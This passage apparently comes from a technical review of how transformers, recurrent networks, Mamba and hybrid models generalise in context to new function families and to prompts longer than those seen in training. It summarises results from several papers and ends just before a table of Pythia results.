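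For independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $y_i x_i$ over a long prompt approaches $(3, 4)$, whatever the training tasks were. The layer multiplies this average by a matrix fixed during training, then by the query. After training on both axes, the matrix keeps both coordinates, so the prediction approaches $3x_1 + 4x_2$, which is correct. After training on the horizontal axis alone, the matrix keeps only the first coordinate, so the prediction approaches $3x_1$. The missing term gives a mean squared error of 16, which is 64 percent of the labels' mean square of 25.

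The general result has the same form. If training tasks come from a single subspace of $r$ dimensions and test tasks from one tilted away from it by an angle $\theta$, the error for long prompts approaches

$$r\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise. If training tasks come from two perpendicular subspaces, the error approaches $\sigma^2$ for every test subspace at an angle between them. In the plane without noise, the theorem guarantees an error below 10 percent of the labels' average mean square once training and test prompts have more than 27 examples.

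The layer succeeds partly because it is too simple to choose an axis. Without softmax, it applies the same matrix to every prompt. An ideal predictor for the training tasks would use the fact that each one lies on an axis. Given slightly noisy labels from the task $(3, 4)$, it would choose the vertical axis, predict about $4x_2$ and have an error of about 9.

A full transformer could work out which subspace a task came from, but Kwon and colleagues found that a six-layer GPT-2 also generalised between the training subspaces on long prompts. A likely reason is that identifying the subspace would have reduced the training loss very little, because the prompts had up to 150 noiseless examples of functions with only 20 inputs, far more than least squares needs.

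Their condition, that the test task lies in the span of the training tasks, isn't enough in general for a full transformer to succeed on the test task. Goddard and colleagues trained models on tasks from a cap of a sphere. Even a narrow cap spans the whole space, since weighted sums of its tasks can produce any other task, yet models trained on narrow caps failed on tasks near the opposite pole.

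### Inputs between two trained directions

The same explanation leads to a different result when the inputs change instead of the coefficients. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one layer of softmax attention. In each prompt, the inputs come from a fixed list of $K$ perpendicular vectors, and the layer has to find the examples whose input equals the query and return their label. It learns to do this by giving the matching input a higher attention score than the others.

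The test replaces the list with $K$ new perpendicular vectors. The scores then depend on the angles between the subspaces that the old and new lists span. If the subspaces are perpendicular, all scores are zero, so the layer attends equally to every input and does no better than guessing. If the subspaces coincide, the layer usually does well.

Suppose the training inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both rotated by 45°. One of the new inputs, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, lies exactly between the old ones. The layer has learned to compare inputs by what distinguishes the two training vectors, and this input has equal amounts of both. As a query, it gets the same score with both new inputs, so the layer splits its attention evenly between them. The layer therefore does no better than guessing on an *input* halfway between two training inputs, although Kwon and colleagues' model did well on a *coefficient vector*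 halfway between two trained directions.

Deng and colleagues also rotated the internal vectors of BERT, an older transformer, and found error patterns like those they had predicted. That experiment tested an ordinary classifier, so it supports the geometric account more than any claim about learning from prompts.

### Sums and products of known functions

Kwon and colleagues also tested their idea on curves. They trained a GPT-2 on multiples of $\cos\pi x$, $\cos 2\pi x$ and $\cos 3\pi x$, one at a time, and it then fitted mixtures of the three with negligible error. This is compatible with Yadlowsky and colleagues' failures with lines and waves, because the frequencies here are fixed. Every mixture is a linear function of the same three quantities, so one regression method covers them all. When the frequency changes from prompt to prompt, no short list of quantities is enough.

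Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used fixed frequencies in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, but got a different result. They trained one GPT-2 on multiples of five functions: $\sin x$, $\cos x$, $\sin 2x$, $\cos 2x$ and $\sin 3x$. They trained a second on the same functions, but with weighted sums of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$ in place of $\sin 3x$. The table gives the squared error after 30 to 39 examples on sums absent from both models' training data. The last column gives the error of random guesses within the function's range.

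| Sum of | Single functions only | One kind of sum in training | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.093 |
| $\sin x$, $\cos 2x$ | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| $\cos x$, $\sin 2x$ | 0.047 | 0.0053 | 0.101 |
| $\cos x$, $\cos 2x$ | 0.0078 | 0.0009 | 0.091 |
| $\sin 2x$, $\cos 2x$ | 0.0048 | 0.0005 | 0.097 |
| All four | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

Including one kind of sum in training reduced the error about thirtyfold on average over these six rows. The second model had evidently learned something about adding functions that it could apply to other pairs, and even to all four functions at once.

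The first model's failures are harder to reconcile with the result of Kwon and colleagues, whose GPT-2 was also trained only on single functions. The experiments differ in number of functions and prompt length, among other things, and neither isolates the cause. Longer prompts may favour a general regression method and shorter ones quick selection.

Products were harder than sums. Training on four other kinds of product reduced the error on $\sin x \cdot \cos 2x$ from 0.023 to 0.002. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaMA-3, when fine-tuned on nested functions, also needed a few combinations in training before it could learn others from the prompt. So its extensive training on text had not given it this ability.

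*Transformers Can Learn Meta-Skills for Task Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Fan, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more optimistic conclusion than Yadlowsky's earlier paper. It reports that transformers can learn unseen families of functions by combining familiar ones, including combinations with a number of parts not seen in training. The two papers are compatible if a model has to learn how to combine functions, as Zhang and colleagues' second model did.

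### Solving new tasks in modular arithmetic

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest case of a general method. Each task is a rule $z = ax + by \bmod 29$, where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. The prompt lists triples $(x, y, z)$, and the model has to predict $z$ for a new pair $(x, y)$ without being told $a$ or $b$. There are $29^2 = 841$ possible tasks.

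A six-layer transformer trained on 256 or more of these tasks could solve the held-out ones. Similarity to a training task helps little, because changing $a$ by 1 changes the answer for every $x$ except 0. Two independent examples determine $a$ and $b$, so a prompt from a held-out task soon becomes impossible under the training distribution, which makes this generalisation out of support.

He et al. propose that the model scales and adds the examples. Suppose the hidden rule has $a = b = 6$, and the prompt shows that $(1, 2)$ gives 18 and $(0, 1)$ gives 6. The query $(3, 7)$ is three times the first pair plus the second, so the model can compute $3 \times 18 + 6 = 60$ and take the remainder modulo 29, which is 2. The model's errors fit this account. After one example, it answered correctly when the query was a multiple of that example, and with more examples it also solved queries that required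 combining them. Four-layer models combined examples well, two-layer models did so only partly, and one-layer models were not deep enough.

The models learned only when every batch contained all the training tasks equally often. With 256 training tasks, the six-layer model learned to solve new tasks but later lost the ability, much as memorised labels replaced copying circuits in earlier experiments. It kept the ability when trained on 512 tasks.

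### No comparison between architectures

Yadlowsky, Wang, Goddard, Kwon, Zhang, He, Deng and their colleagues trained only transformers or single attention layers, and Fan and colleagues also report on transformers. Least squares and the small networks fitted to individual prompts serve only as reference points. The transformers' successes and failures on new families of functions therefore don't show whether they are better or worse than recurrent or state-space models. Mamba did well in the regression tests by Grazzi and colleagues, but those results don't establish how it would handle a family of functions absent from its training data.

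The theory does show that this kind of generalisation doesn't require a record of every token. Kwon and colleagues' model uses the examples only through a running sum, which fits in a fixed-size state, as the single gradient step did. A state-space layer that kept this sum and used the same weights would generalise to the same tasks, which had zero probability in training. Modular arithmetic also needs little memory, since identifying one of 841 tasks takes less than 10 bits.

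We don't yet know which method each architecture learns. Goddard and colleagues' transformers generalised by departing from the ideal predictor for their training data, and another architecture might depart from it differently. Training Mamba and an LSTM on the same spherical caps would show whether they also need about 120° to generalise.

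## Prompts longer than those seen in training

Experiments on long prompts include recurrent and state-space models, which experiments on new kinds of function leave out. Recurrent networks have done better on prompts longer than those seen in training than on other departures from the training data. Transformers often fail badly on these prompts, though often for reasons that have little to do with attention.

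### From 32 examples to 1,024

Lee and colleagues trained their thirteen architectures on prompts of 32 examples and tested them on prompts of up to 1,024. More examples should make each task easier. In associative recall, for instance, a model can look up the answer only if the queried key is among the examples. If half of the 40 symbols in the hardest version serve as keys, the queried key appears among 31 examples with probability $1 - 0.95^{31}$, or about 80 percent, and among 63 examples with probability 96 percent.

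For each architecture, the table shows the run that did best at the longest prompt length used in training. The tasks are the medium-difficulty versions of recall (30 symbols), linear regression (10 inputs) and clustering (sorting points into four clusters). Recall and clustering scores are accuracy in percent. Regression scores are squared error as a percentage of the labels' mean square, so always answering zero scores 100. The clustering columns start at 64 examples.

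| Architecture | Recall, 32 | Recall, 1,024 | Regression error, 32 | Regression error, 1,024 | Clustering, 64 | Clustering, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 90 | 79 | 1 | 6 | 83 | 85 |
| LSTM | 91 | 49 | 2 | 8 | 83 | 81 |
| Plain RNN | 76 | 78 | 6 | 4 | 68 | 65 |
| RetNet | 92 | 62 | 0 | 1 | 81 | 78 |
| RWKV | 92 | 40 | 0 | 3 | 82 | 83 |
| Dynamic convolution | 86 | 88 | 4 | 3 | 61 | 60 |
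| Lightweight convolution | 76 | 74 | 7 | 7 | 60 | 62 |
| Mamba | 91 | 19 | 0 | 46 | 83 | 46 |
| H3 | 91 | 6 | 1 | 69 | 75 | 63 |
| Hyena | 91 | 4 | 1 | 99 | 83 | 23 |
| S4 | 81 | 7 | 4 | 109 | 53 | 23 |
| GPT-2 | 91 | 78 | 0 | 259 | 77 | 43 |
| Llama 2 | 91 | 3 | 0 | 93 | 80 | 32 |

The GRU performs most consistently. RetNet and RWKV barely decline on regression and clustering but decline considerably on recall. Mamba, H3, Hyena, S4 and the Llama 2 design decline on all three tasks. The GPT-2 design has by far the largest error on regression but keeps most of its accuracy on recall. The convolutional networks hardly change, as one would expect, since they use only a fixed number of recent tokens.

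The recurrent networks' lead is smaller on harder versions of the tasks. With 40 symbols, recall falls from 74 to 24 percent for the LSTM, from 71 to 54 percent for the GRU and from 79 to 26 percent for RetNet. RWKV does best among the recurrent networks, at 68 percent. Hyena, Mamba and RWKV improve just beyond the trained length, to between 96 and 99 percent at 64 examples, and decline only later. On regression with 20 inputs, RetNet's error reaches 9 percent at 1,024 examples. The GRU's error is 25 percent at the trained length, drops to 8 percent at 128 examples and then climbs to 34 percent, so it holds up partly because it was less accurate to begin with.

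Long prompts help most on clustering. With eight clusters, RWKV's accuracy, averaged over all its runs, rises from 53 percent at 32 examples to 61 percent at 1,024. Mamba's best run reaches 70 percent at 256 examples, the highest score of any architecture, then falls to 59 percent. The Llama 2 design also improves at first, from 53 to 64 percent, but ends at 13 percent, about chance.

Performance at the trained length was a poor predictor of performance on longer prompts. On recall with 40 symbols and 256 examples, the Mamba run that had done best at 32 examples scored 37 percent, below the Mamba average of 52 percent.

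### Positions without training

The simplest explanation for the transformers' failures is that they encode positions. The GPT-2 design uses a learned vector for each position, but training prompts with 32 examples fill only about 64 positions, so the vectors for later positions are untrained. Llama 2's rotary encoding has no such vectors, but over long distances it produces combinations of rotations that did not occur in training.

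Lee and colleagues tested this by training otherwise identical transformers with five encoding options. Sinusoidal encoding adds fixed waves to the token vectors, and ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The fifth option is no encoding, which still leaves a transformer partly sensitive to order. The table gives averages over all runs at 1,024 examples, in the same units and at the same difficulty as before. At 32 examples, all five had about 91 percent accuracy on recall, an error below 1 percent on regression and 78 percent accuracy on clustering.

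| Encoding | Recall | Regression error | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 67 | 60 |
| Sinusoidal | 80 | 244 | 47 |
| Learned | 46 | 155 | 50 |
| ALiBi | 24 | 180 | 35 |
| Rotary | 6 | 201 | 51 |

Removing the positional encoding changes the ranking of architectures on recall. The average transformer without one does better than the GRU's best run. With 40 symbols and 1,024 examples, the best transformer run without an encoding reaches 98 percent and the best with sinusoidal encoding reaches 100 percent, compared with 68 percent for RWKV. Attention can therefore look things up in very long prompts, and the Llama 2 design's collapse on this task is mostly due to how it represents position.

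On regression, even the transformer without a positional encoding loses most of its accuracy, so untrained positions can't be the only cause. Lee and colleagues also trained the same five variants on children's stories, where the one without an encoding predicted text worst and ALiBi predicted it best.

### Attention that spreads as the prompt grows

As the calculation for induction heads showed, attention to a single match weakens as the prompt grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this dispersion is unavoidable. Suppose the highest and lowest attention scores differ by at most $\delta$, and the softmax divides scores by a temperature $\theta$ before it exponentiates them. Then the share $\alpha$ of any one token among $n$ satisfies

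$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}.$$

With a finite vocabulary, the attention scores in every layer of a trained transformer stay within fixed limits, so $\delta$ can't grow with the prompt. Every token's share of the attention must then shrink towards zero as the prompt gets longer.

How soon this matters depends on the spread $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of code. The average over attention heads was 5.69. At a temperature of 1, a head with that spread can give any one of 4,000 tokens at most about 7 percent of its attention. The widest spread was 14.78, and the upper limit restricts such a head only beyond 2.6 million tokens. A few sharp heads can therefore still single out a token at lengths where an average head can't.

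Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. At those sizes, the head attended almost only to the largest item, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the set size. They suggest adjusting the temperature to the input, though they call this an ad hoc remedy. Setting a trained model's temperature to zero, so that only the top score counts, can reduce accuracy because the top score sometimes belongs to the wrong item.

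*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) distinguishes two problems, dispersion and poor resolution. With dispersion, the right item has the highest score but gets too small a share of the attention. With poor resolution, the scores have small errors that don't matter among 16 items but change which item scores highest among thousands. In one network trained on sets of at most 16, dispersion was the whole problem. The network found the largest of 4,096 items 42 percent of the time, but the same weights were right on at least 99.96 percent of sets at zero temperature, where the highest-scoring item gets all the attention. Mohsenvand's full design, which also compares items inside the layer and trains at zero temperature from the start, was right on at least 99.95 percent of sets of 16,384. This is strong evidence that attention can work at a thousand times its training length. The result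 doesn't carry over directly to ordinary transformers, because the layer keeps a state for every pair of items and its computation grows with the cube of the number of items.

Dispersion is a threat when the answer depends on a few tokens in a growing crowd. Lee and colleagues' recall task is different, because the keys repeat. If a fraction $f$ of the examples match the query, and a match scores higher than a mismatch by $\beta$ (at a temperature of 1), the matches together get a share of

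$$\frac{f e^{\beta}}{f e^{\beta} + 1 - f},$$

which doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. This may be why removing the positional encoding was enough to rescue recall. A prompt that mentions the relevant fact once, among thousands of others, would be a harder test.

### A recurrent state outside its trained range

A recurrent model has no position vectors and no softmax over the prompt, but its state can reach values that it never had in training. Consider one number in the state that keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its old value at each step and adds 1:

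$$s_t = \lambda s_{t-1} + 1, \qquad s_t = \frac{1-\lambda^t}{1-\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda = 0.9$, the number is within 1 percent of its limit of 10 after 64 tokens, so the rest of the network has trained on the whole range. If $\lambda = 0.99$, it has reached only 47 after 64 tokens and later approaches 100, a value the network was never trained on. Slow forgetting lets a model use distant tokens, but it also makes the state more likely to leave the range covered in training.

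A GRU has some protection against this. Each update averages the old state with a new value between −1 and 1, so the state can't leave that interval. An LSTM's cell state has no such bound, which may partly explain why the LSTM did worse than the GRU on long recall prompts.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes the "unexplored states hypothesis", that recurrent models fail on long sequences because training covers only some of the states those sequences lead to. The paper tested this by training the official Mamba-2 language models for 100 more steps, without always starting from an empty state. In the most direct version, each sequence started from the final state of another. All the models could then handle sequences of 32,000 tokens, as measured by how well they predicted text at each position. A model can do this fairly well from recent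 text alone, so the result shows that the models stopped breaking down on long sequences, but not that they remember everything they have read.

The same caution applies to the recurrent networks' good results on long prompts. Lee and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks, RetNet, and RWKV may hold up because they rely more on nearby context. Relying on nearby context does little harm in their tasks. In the recall task with 40 symbols, for example, the last 63 examples are enough to answer 96 percent of queries, however many examples came before.

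### Shortcuts that break on longer sequences

Two papers from 2022 had already given recurrent networks a reputation for handling long inputs well. Neither paper tests in-context learning, because the rule in each task stays the same and the model can store it in its weights. But they show how a model can fit every training length with a method that fails on longer inputs.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies machines whose next state depends only on the current state and the next input, such as a switch that flips at every 1 and stays put at every 0. A recurrent network can follow the switch token by token with one bit of memory. A transformer with a few layers can't take a hundred steps in a row, but it can use attention to count all the 1s at once and a feed-forward block to decide whether the count is odd or even. Liu and colleagues call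 this kind of solution a shortcut and prove that one exists for every such machine, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. In their experiments, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 percent accurate on each of the 19 machines they tried.

The feed-forward block has to learn whether each count of 1s is odd or even separately, and it can learn this only for counts that occur in training. Among 100 random bits, the number of 1s is nearly always between 35 and 65, and a million such sequences would probably not include one with 80. When Liu and colleagues made 1s more or less common than in training, the transformers' accuracy fell. It dropped sharply on longer sequences, while an LSTM stayed perfect in both tests.

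They also tested whether unfamiliar positions caused the problem. Randomly shifting the positions during training, so that the model had trained on every position in the test, helped but didn't fix it. Having the transformer write down the state after every token and attend mainly to recent tokens did fix it. These changes make the transformer work step by step, like a recurrent network, so the weakness comes from doing the whole computation in one pass, not from attention itself.

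In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. They grouped the tasks by the kind of memory an ideal machine would need to solve them. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best run for five of the tasks.

| Task | Chance | Plain RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
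|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even count | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Simple modular arithmetic | 20 | 100 | 100 | 24 |
| Reversing a string | 50 | 62 | 61 | 62 |
| Duplicating a string | 50 | 50 | 58 | 53 |
| Sorting | 20 | 28 | 99 | 92 |

The recurrent networks have a clear advantage only on the first two tasks, where a small fixed memory is enough. None of the three architectures can reverse or duplicate long strings, but a recurrent network with an added memory tape did both perfectly. Delétang and colleagues blame the transformers' failures on positional encodings. A transformer's first-layer activations for sequences of length 50 looked much like those for length 40, but at length 150 they looked completely different.

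The duplication result seems to conflict with later copying experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, in which transformers copied longer strings better than Mamba and an LSTM did. A likely reason is that those transformers wrote the copy one symbol at a time and could use the last few symbols to find their place in the original. In the main experiments of Delétang and colleagues, the models had to produce the whole copy without seeing their own output.

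*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) finds that recurrence can greatly improve how well a model tracks a changing state on longer sequences, and that enlarging a fixed-depth transformer does not bring comparable gains. But recurrence helped only when the model represented operations and positions in a suitable way, and accuracy still fell close to chance on much longer sequences.

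### Image reconstruction, where the order reverses

In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026) found a task on which transformers, unlike Mamba, can handle prompts longer than those seen in training. The model receives small patches from random places in an image of a handwritten character, each with its coordinates, and must fill in the patches at other coordinates. In the standard set-up, they trained Mamba on 1 to 1,024 patches per image.

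Mamba's reconstructions kept improving as prompts grew to about twice the longest length seen in training. At about four times that length they deteriorated sharply, and they soon became worse than predicting the average patch. Adding layers or enlarging the state did not change the length at which this happened, but training on longer sequences did. The transformers improved with more patches and then stayed level, even far beyond their training length. They were trained and run on shorter sequences than Mamba because they need more compute, so the comparison doesn't cover the same absolute lengths.

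Mamba's collapse probably wasn't caused by a lack of memory. The images have 128 × 128 pixels and each patch has 16, so 1,024 random patches cover about 63 percent of an image and 4,096 cover about 98 percent. Mamba broke down when additional patches contained hardly any new information to store. It also handled additional queries better than additional patches, failing only at about 16 times the number of queries used in training. Rathjens and colleagues suggest that queries are easier because they add no new information to the state.

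Further tests showed that how fast Mamba updates its state depends on the sequence lengths it trains on. Rathjens and colleagues gave Mamba models 16,384 patches from one image and then switched to another. After 8,192 patches of the second image, a model trained on up to 1,024 patches showed only that image, while one trained on up to 4,096 still showed traces of the first.

Unlike in most tests of length, training had covered every position the transformers needed, because the only positions were coordinates within the image. Rathjens and colleagues think this is probably why the transformers succeeded. This result and the gains from removing positional encodings on recall are good evidence that untrained positions, rather than attention, cause many of the failures on long prompts.

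### Architecture, positional encoding or training length

The architecture matters most when a task requires many updates in sequence, as with the switch. A transformer that answers in one pass has to replace those steps with a shortcut, which may depend on quantities, such as large counts, that only longer sequences contain. For lookup, positional encoding can matter more than the choice between attention and recurrence. A transformer's average recall at 1,024 examples ranged from 6 to 89 percent depending on the encoding. For Mamba, the range of lengths in training determines the length at which it fails, and 100 well-chosen training steps greatly increased that length in Mamba-2.

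Training on longer sequences is the most general remedy. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves guarantees for transformers with limited numerical precision that cover new sequences and longer ones together. It also finds that increasing the training length can be exponentially more efficient than adding more samples. However, when Rathjens and colleagues extended Mamba's training to 65,536 patches, the model did much better on long sequences but worse on short ones. Telling Mamba the length in advance improved its results within the trained range but made it generalise less well beyond it.

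## Tests of pretrained language models

In experiments on small models, researchers choose exactly what the training data contain. But a pretrained language model is trained on billions or trillions of tokens of web text, books and code, and nobody knows for certain what those data leave out. A test question that looks new may have been on a website for years. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing models trained on the same data or by writing prompts whose answers no training text could supply, and the most useful studies do both.

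### Mamba at 2.8 and 8 billion parameters

Grazzi and colleagues, whose regression tests showed no advantage for transformers over Mamba, also tested pretrained language models. They used 27 tasks, such as translating a word into Spanish, forming a plural, naming a country's capital or picking an element out of a list, and gave the models five examples of the task each time. The largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as the transformers Pythia and GPT-J and came close to Llama 7B. It also beat RWKV models of similar size. But many of these tasks rely on knowledge already stored in the model's weights, so the examples only have to indicate which stored relation to use.

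Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, made a larger and better controlled comparison at Nvidia. They trained a transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They then trained a transformer, a Mamba-2 and a hybrid on 3.5 trillion. On five common tests of language understanding, the state-space models did as well as the transformer or better. They did much worse on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25 percent:

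| Model | Training tokens | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 38.3 | 46.3 |
| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 28.9 | 29.2 |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| Hybrid | 3.5 trillion | 51.5 | 53.6 |

When Waleffe and colleagues left out the lettered options and compared the probabilities of the full answers, the three models trained on 1.1 trillion tokens all scored 38 or 39 percent with five examples. The state-space models had learned as much as the transformer, and the early gap arose because they couldn't connect an answer to its letter. With more training (and a different batch size and learning rate), the 17-point gap between Mamba-2 and the transformer shrank to 1.4 points. Results at 1.1 trillion tokens alone would have made slow learning look like a limit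 of the architecture.

The transformer still gained more from the examples, 4.4 points compared with 1.4 for Mamba-2 and 2.1 for the hybrid. This is some evidence that it learns better from context, although the other two started higher and so may have had less to learn about the format.

The phone-book test is harder to pass by recalling training data because the experimenter makes up the numbers. The transformer was almost always right on phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest input it was trained on. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to fail at about 500 tokens, and the extra training didn't help Mamba-2. Their wrong answers usually had several digits right, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory".

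As with the smaller Mamba models, the copying bound can't explain the failure, since the state of this Mamba-2 holds about 59 million numbers.

### Retrieval when the question comes first

If the prompt names the person before the phone book begins, a model has to store only that person's number. Waleffe and colleagues found that this order helped the state-space models, but the models' accuracy still fell at lengths well below 4,096 tokens.

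In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) investigated the reason in two Mamba-2 models, an 8-billion-parameter one from Nvidia and a 7.3-billion-parameter one trained mainly for code. They put a marker word in front of the right entry, which more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy on long phone books. The model could therefore store and report the number when the entry was marked as important.

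Without the marker, Mamba lacked a timely signal that an entry was relevant. Its gates depend only on the current token's representation, so the model must first add information about the earlier question to the representations of the entry's tokens. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect when this had happened. With the marker, it took only one or two layers for the representation to show that an entry was relevant. Without it, the signal took nearly ten layers to reach full strength, and the gates reflected it several layers later. By then, some of the layers most important for storing the number had already processed it.

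Yarden and colleagues confirmed the role of the gates by changing them directly. They ran the model on a marked prompt, recorded the gate values at the ten digits of the right number, and inserted these values into a run without the marker. Accuracy rose almost to its level on the marked prompt. Scaling up the gates at those digits made accuracy nearly perfect.

A transformer avoids this problem by keeping every entry, but Mamba can avoid it too. Jelassi and colleagues trained small Mamba models on a similar lookup task, with the key first, and the models generalised perfectly to longer sequences. Training on ordinary text evidently encourages early selection less than training on a task that consists only of such selection.

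### Hybrids at scale

Only 4 of the 56 layers in Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid are attention layers, while 24 are Mamba-2 layers and 28 are feed-forward layers. The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks, by 2.65 points on average. A version trained further on long texts answered phone-book questions perfectly, even in prompts of more than 150,000 tokens. As in the much smaller MambaFormer, adding a little attention was enough to restore the ability to look up information in the prompt.

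*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrids with Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-2 layers, the recurrent layers also contribute to retrieval by helping to build the query that determines what softmax attention looks up.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, compared a hybrid and a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. The hybrid has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. After 1.4 trillion training tokens, it scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 47.2 for full attention. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 84.3 on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that require finding and combining information in long prompts, against 81.3 for full attention. A second hybrid, built with Gated DeltaNet, scored 80.5 on the same test, slightly below full attention, so the choice of recurrent layer mattered as much as the choice between a hybrid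 and a transformer.

Hybrids are now among the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that three of every four attention layers in the model use the fixed-size memory from Kimi Linear. But without a matching transformer for comparison, we can't tell from the model's scores what effect those layers have.

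The comparison between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 comes closest to isolating the effect of architecture. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. After the main training, Merrill and colleagues found the hybrid ahead on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind on code and general question answering. After a further stage on selected data, the hybrid led in all five areas. The table gives RULER scores after both models had also trained on long texts. YaRN rescales a model's rotary position encoding for long prompts, and DroPE removes the encoding.

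| Model and method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

The transformer, Olmo 3, is better on short prompts, and the hybrid is better on long ones. At 64,000 tokens, replacing attention layers with recurrent ones raised the score by 6 points, and removing the positional encoding raised it by another 8, so positional encoding again matters as much as architecture. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the hybrid replaces only those layers. The comparison shows that recurrence can beat local attention, but it doesn't test a model without full attention.

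Merrill and colleagues did include a purely recurrent model in a smaller study, with sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They fitted the loss of each architecture to

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.22$ for all architectures, $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The transformer then needs $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}$, or about 1.8, times as many tokens to make the last term equally small. The purely recurrent model also had a lower loss than the transformer at the sizes tested.

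A model with a lower loss wasn't necessarily better at looking up information in its context. In a separate test, Merrill and colleagues trained small models on short programs that list some bits and then look up the one at a given position. The transformer was nearly perfect, while the purely recurrent model got 68 percent right with 128 bits, when guessing would get 50 percent. The recurrent model did better than the transformer at tracking the values of five variables as a program repeatedly swapped them. Only the hybrid model stayed nearly perfect when a program combined the two tasks.

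### Flipped labels and invented symbols

When a prompt labels some film reviews "positive" or "negative" and asks for the label of another, a model can answer correctly from what it learned about reviews in training. Min and colleagues (2022), cited in *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), found that language models often classify correctly even when the labels in the examples are shuffled. Success on such a prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model learned anything from the examples.

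One remedy is to flip the labels, as Singh and colleagues did with handwritten characters, so that every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative". Another is to use invented symbols as labels, such as "foo" and "bar". The second test is easier to interpret, because a model that fails with flipped labels may have learned the pattern in the prompt but been unable to override what it already knew. With invented symbols, it has nothing to override. Niu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues, in which smaller models relied heavily on the usual meanings of labels, while large ones could learn from unrelated labels.

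Lee and colleagues ran a flipped-label test on a range of architectures. They trained models of about 33 million parameters from scratch on 5.12 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. Each test example described an event and then a feeling, such as a girl scraping her knee and being sad. Each prompt contained equal numbers of happy and sad examples, followed by a new example that stopped just before the feeling. The researchers built 2,000 prompts for each number of examples, then repeated the test with "happy" and "sad" swapped throughout.

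With ordinary labels, accuracy rose over the first few examples and soon levelled off. Lee and colleagues think the models learned only that the next word should be one of the two labels. With flipped labels, most architectures failed, including the transformers. The exception was Hyena, which improved steadily up to five examples per class.

Hyena's success is hard to interpret. With more examples, its accuracy improved on flipped labels, but on ordinary labels it peaked early and then declined, and Lee and colleagues could not reconcile the two results. The added examples may have weakened the influence of the event's meaning without teaching the model the new labels, which would make its answers less accurate with ordinary labels and less consistently wrong with flipped ones. The other models' failure is also weak evidence about large models, because Wei and colleagues found that performance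 on flipped labels depends on size.

The same models differed more in how much they gained from earlier text. Lee and colleagues measured how much the loss fell between an early token and a late one, and it fell most for transformers and Mamba. The LSTM and the dynamic convolution had similar overall losses, but the LSTM gained clearly more from context.

### Random tokens in the Pythia models

Niu and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and some Llama models, on meaningless patterns of randomly chosen tokens. No training text would contain these sequences, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

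In the simplest task, the input is 10 random tokens followed by another token, then 10 unrelated tokens, then the first 10 again, and the model must predict the token that followed them. A harder version inserts 10 different random tokens into the pattern each time. In another task, each example copies one token from a list of four, always from the same position, and the model must do the same with a new list. In the last task, the label depends on which of two target tokens appears among 10 distractors. The table gives accuracy in percent.

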